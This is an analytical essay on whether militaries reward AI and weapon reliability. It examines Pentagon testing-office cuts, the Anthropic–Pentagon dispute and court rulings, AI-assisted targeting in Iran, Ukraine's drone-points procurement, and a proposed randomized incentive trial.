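The competition has changed only when somebody gives up money, time or a capability because of how a system performed. A government can adopt a common test, sign a declaration and praise reliability in speeches without changing what it buys. Five indicators help to find decisions where somebody did give something up, though each can mislead.

| Indicator | Sign of a real change | How it can mislead |
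|---|---|---|
| Who wins contracts | A better-tested system beats one that is cheaper or available sooner | The winner may owe the order to politics, or to a lack of other bidders |
| What delays a fielding decision | Officials hold a system back until it passes a test | Paperwork and budgets also cause delays, and a team that tests early may need no delay |
| Spending and staff for testing | Testers' resources keep pace with the systems they have to cover | Money can pay for duplicate tests, and good simulators can make testing cheaper |
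| Disclosure of failures | The ministry publishes failures along with the number of trials | More testing finds more failures, so a careful ministry can look worse |
| Withdrawal of unreliable systems | Forces stop using a system that keeps failing | They may keep a bad system because they have no other, or drop a good one for unrelated reasons |

Disclosure is the easiest sign to misread, because a ministry that tests more will find more failures to disclose. If the same drone fails on 2 percent of its flights, a ministry that runs 1,000 trials will find about 20 failures, one that runs 100 will find about two, and one that runs no trials will find none.

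### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most operational tests themselves. The office checks their plans and results, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, so a service can't easily hide a bad result.

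In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his reason, which was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy good weapons quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The table adds up the authorized civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

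| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The starting total is uncertain. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees. It cites another part of GAO's report for a fall from 126 posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also puts the cut at nearly 100 posts. Whichever total is right, the office had regained some posts by January, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare, once its largest section, had five of its 19 posts left.

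The office also cut the list of programs it oversees from 265 to 173. Going by the totals in the table, it had about three programs per post before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. With the old list, the January figure would have been nearly six. A ministry can therefore improve its ratio of testers to programs by overseeing fewer programs. GAO found that several factors had shortened the list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the reduction.

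Fast-track programs get the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a route that skips some of the usual purchasing steps. The office's staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid operational tests.

GAO credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes. But it found that the remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, including some in unfamiliar kinds of warfare. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months staff had no access to the central store of test data that the contractor ran. GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

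Nobody has publicly traced a weapon's failure to the cuts, but that is weak reassurance because an office with fewer people will document fewer failures whether or not the weapons get worse. The public can also see less of what the office documents. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. The signatories are critics who call the cuts a "purge", but anyone can check whether the reports are online.

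Official language moved the other way in June 2026, when Trump signed a national security memorandum that made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum named no office to do the assurance work and directed no money to it, while requiring the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month.

### What Anthropic refused

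The dispute arose from Hegseth's order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had supplied Claude to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and since July 2025 it had held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms already let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions in the negotiations but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

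Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was about reliability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes emails in which Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given how grave a mistake could be. In its complaint, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reposted, the company wrote that it had never tested Claude for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about rights, though it also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than the user intended.

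A supplier with no test results has good reason to withhold a product. But a lack of tests doesn't show that the product would fail, and the Pentagon could have run its own trials. It already evaluated each new version of Claude before approving it for operations.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's basic position was that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a weapon within the law. This was in effect also an argument about reliability. A commander who plans around a tool has to know that it will work when needed, and a system that declines a lawful order is not doing what its operators intend.

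Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. He later told the court that the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the break, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

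On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his term. The company refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". He formally did so on March 3 under two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract and its technical safeguards ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept the models from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. In a memo to staff, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He later apologized publicly for the memo's tone and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.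 OpenAI released only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how far its limits differ in practice from the ones the Pentagon rejected.

### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The technical evidence was one-sided. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, that version does not change, and Anthropic cannot see it, alter it or switch it off. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

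On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that good intentions make no difference. On the point about installed versions, the court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's fear of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority found no retaliation, reasoning that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of safety advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s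 “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

AI's unreliability helped the government. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used much the same premise to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

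Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive, subversive acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

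Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the outcome, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete.

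A supplier that admitted a limit on its product lost its business to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Other suppliers may decide to keep their doubts to themselves. But the Pentagon also raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This makes it more resilient because it depends less on any one vendor. Neither court decided whether Claude could be trusted to run an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon has published no test showing that Claude's replacements do any better.

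### AI targeting in Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Central Command still used Claude in the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude, working inside the targeting platform Maven, helped generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. So the Pentagon relied on a system that it was officially withdrawing for reasons that had little to do with how well the system worked.

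These figures measure speed. The Pentagon has not published how many proposed targets people rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong place. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean that 13 strikes hit the wrong place, and a rate of one in 100 would mean 130. A handful of press reports isn't enough to show which rate is closer to the truth.

The best-documented error is the school strike that Cole and Wilkinson link to AI and out-of-date data. It hit the southern city of Minab on the first day and killed more than 100 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had also found old data, but that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts include old data, but AI's part remains unproven. If the error was already in a list of targets that people had compiled, a more accurate model would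 not have helped, but a routine check on the age of each record might have.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about Iran, because HalluLens dates from early 2025, before the models the Pentagon now uses, and tests recall of facts, whereas a targeting system works from the intelligence its users supply. Their complaint about missing evidence is stronger. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects and has not said publicly where the projects stand.

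### How Ukraine's points system works

In Ukraine, the people who fly drones help decide which ones the state buys. Under the government's Army of Drones Bonus program, a unit that hits a Russian target uploads video of the strike. Officials check the video and award the unit points, which it spends in Brave1 Market, an online catalog of drones, jammers and ground robots. The state then pays the manufacturer and delivers the equipment. Units also get drones through ordinary military supply and from donors.

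In 2025 a destroyed tank earned up to 40 points, and a Vampire, a large night bomber, cost 43 points. The government adjusts the point values to steer the fighting. It raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six and later to 12. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the program, said the first increase changed priorities at the front within a month.

The system rewards drones that survive jamming, but only indirectly. Suppose one drone costs 4 points and hits its target on 20 percent of flights in a jammed sector, while another costs 6 points and hits on 40 percent. A unit spends 20 points per hit with the first and 15 with the second, so it has good reason to choose the second. Because the unit choosing the drone also sees how it performs, the system removes a weakness of ordinary procurement, in which the officials who choose a weapon rarely see it in action.

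Units upload their hits but not their misses. The government learns which drones sell and how many targets units destroy, but it can't tell from the points alone how many drones a unit lost for each success. A manufacturer could sell well because its drone is cheap, it delivers quickly, or the best pilots happen to like the drone.

A strike that nobody can film earns no points, however useful it was. Units that already score well can buy more equipment, even if a weaker unit holds a more important stretch of the front. A Ukrainian soldier told the BBC in July 2025 that units wasted time claiming one another's hits and struck vehicles that were already out of action to earn extra points. The government has since extended rewards to other work, such as delivering supplies by robot. This reduces the bias toward kills, but officials now have more point values to get right.

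Militaries in combat also have a reason to make drones resistant to jamming even when no points are awarded for it. Russia began using large numbers of fiber-optic drones in 2024, and Ukraine copied them, even though they are heavier and have a shorter range. The two enemies competed by raising a standard, and each could quickly see what the other had gained. But the technique has little to do with AI, and they learned its value by losing drones every day, which does not happen to two militaries at peace.

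### Did makers of failing drones lose business?

The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have documented failures by several Western companies whose drones were sent to Ukraine or tested in military trials. The table draws on their reports.

| Maker and drone | Reported failure | What happened to its business |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio (US), reconnaissance drone | Russian jamming made early models perform badly in Ukraine | Skydio built a more resistant model, and Ukraine asked for thousands. In 2024 Skydio lost a US Army competition to a smaller rival |
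| Anduril (US), Altius attack drone | It crashed and missed targets in Ukraine, and front-line users dropped it in 2024 | Britain agreed to buy more for Ukraine in March 2025, and Taiwan received its first that August |
| Stark (Germany), Virtus attack drone | It missed on all four attempts in British and German trials in 2025 | Germany gave it a large order in early 2026 |
| Helsing (Germany), HX-2 attack drone | It had trouble taking off in front-line trials | Ukraine held off on further orders, according to Bloomberg, while Germany placed a large one. Helsing disputed the account |

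In the Altius and HX-2 cases, people close to the fighting reportedly stopped using or ordering the drone while a government farther away bought more. The same gap between users and buyers appears in the evidence on Chinese and American attitudes. Skydio is the best example of failure leading to a better product. It also lost an Army competition, but the Army gave no public sign that jamming in Ukraine had decided the result, so the defeat doesn't show that failure lost it business.

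Four cases can't establish a pattern, especially since reporters are more likely to investigate companies that win big contracts. Anduril and Stark also reasonably respond that they test hard and expect to crash drones during development. A ministry that canceled orders after every failed trial would give suppliers a reason to run fewer trials. Failures in testing matter less than whether the version that troops receive has fixed the fault, and none of these buyers has published results that would show this.

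### Has the language of safety lowered the bar?

All of these indicators depend on a ministry knowing how safe a system has to be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have blurred that standard, and they call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found the formal analysis of risk. In Starr's view, engineers estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, and society decides, through its political institutions, how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The United States kept such thresholds during its arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason to exempt AI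 from them because of competition with China.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have kept the terms of safety engineering but dropped their meaning. In that field, "safety" means preventing a system from harming people, equipment or its surroundings, and a "safety case" is an argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated threshold. AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment with human intentions, and they may present a safety case without any agreed threshold. Officials then hear that someone has assessed a model for safety, although nobody has shown that it would meet the standard for an ordinary weapon. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They expect a race to the bottom that leaves American forces with systems an enemy can exploit.

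The charge helps explain how a contest over safety could achieve nothing. If each supplier defines its own test, all of them can improve their scores without making any weapon more dependable. But there are several replies to the charge.

Established methods of testing military AI may not be enough. Khlaaf and West want AI to meet established assurance standards, and few AI safety advocates would object to that for a targeting system. Withers, Kim and Chiu would reply that a model can pass conventional tests and still pursue the wrong objective, so testers need new methods and new terms for them. Testers could add these methods while keeping the old thresholds.

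Delay is also more dangerous in war. A power company can leave a reactor switched off until it is safe, but a force without a working air defense system loses people to enemy missiles. Hegseth relies on this argument when he says that slowness is riskier than imperfection. It can justify a lower threshold in an emergency, but there must still be a threshold, because a commander needs to know the failure rate to compare the danger of using a system with the danger of waiting.

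The events of 2026 offer evidence for and against the idea that AI safety language mainly serves to speed up military adoption. Anthropic uses such language more than almost any other company, and it gave up a large customer instead of agreeing to a use it thought unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. But its model also helped to choose targets in Iran, and the public has seen no failure rate for that work. AI safety language played no part in the clearest cut to military testing, which Hegseth justified as a way to save money.

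Khlaaf and West rely mainly on historical and conceptual evidence and do not measure thresholds before and after AI companies entered the defense market. A researcher could check their claim by comparing the failure rates that ministries allowed in contracts for older targeting systems with those in contracts for AI systems doing the same job. If the newer contracts allow more failures, or state no rate at all, Khlaaf and West are right that thresholds have loosened, though the comparison would not show who caused the change.

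### A comparison that would isolate an incentive

None of these cases shows what a reward or penalty does by itself, because too much else changed at the same time. The Pentagon cut its testing office while rewriting its purchasing rules and adopting new kinds of AI, and no similar office escaped the cuts to serve as a comparison. Anthropic's exclusion involved disputes over surveillance, politics and control as well as a claim about reliability. The Iran campaign has no published error rate to compare with an earlier war. Ukrainian units were already trying to survive jamming before anyone offered them points.

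A ministry could learn much more from a fair trial of the incentive. Suppose it buys small drones from 20 suppliers and picks ten of the suppliers at random to earn a bonus for each extra mission their drones complete under jamming. The other ten receive a fixed price equal to the first group's average payment. Independent testers fly randomly chosen drones against jammers that no supplier has seen, once before the scheme starts and again a year later.

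| Group | Failures before | Failures a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for reliability | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Fixed price | 20% | 16% | −4 points |

With these invented results, the bonus would account for 6 points of the improvement. The other 4 would probably have come anyway, as parts and software got better. If the ministry had looked only at the first group, it would have overstated the effect by two-thirds. The number of suppliers matters as much as the number of flights, because the ministry can't learn how other companies respond to a bonus from thousands of flights by one company's drone. It would also have to watch for suppliers in the fixed-price group that improve their drones in the hope of joining the scheme.

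Ukraine could run a version of this trial without denying anyone equipment. Its government already changes the point values of targets on known dates. It could offer half of its units extra points for hits in heavily jammed sectors a month before offering them to the rest. It could also ask all units to report every launch, then compare which drones the two groups buy and how often those drones succeed.

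Such trials would measure how suppliers and users at home respond, but not how rival states do. No one can randomly assign rival states to groups, and there are too few of them for averages to be reliable. The nearest substitute is to check whether a rival's demands change after one military changes its own. If one military began to publish and pay for jamming resistance in drones but not in ground vehicles, analysts could check whether its rival's tenders then started to demand more jamming resistance in drones than in ground vehicles. They would need to save those tenders as they appeared, because the PLA's may not stay online.
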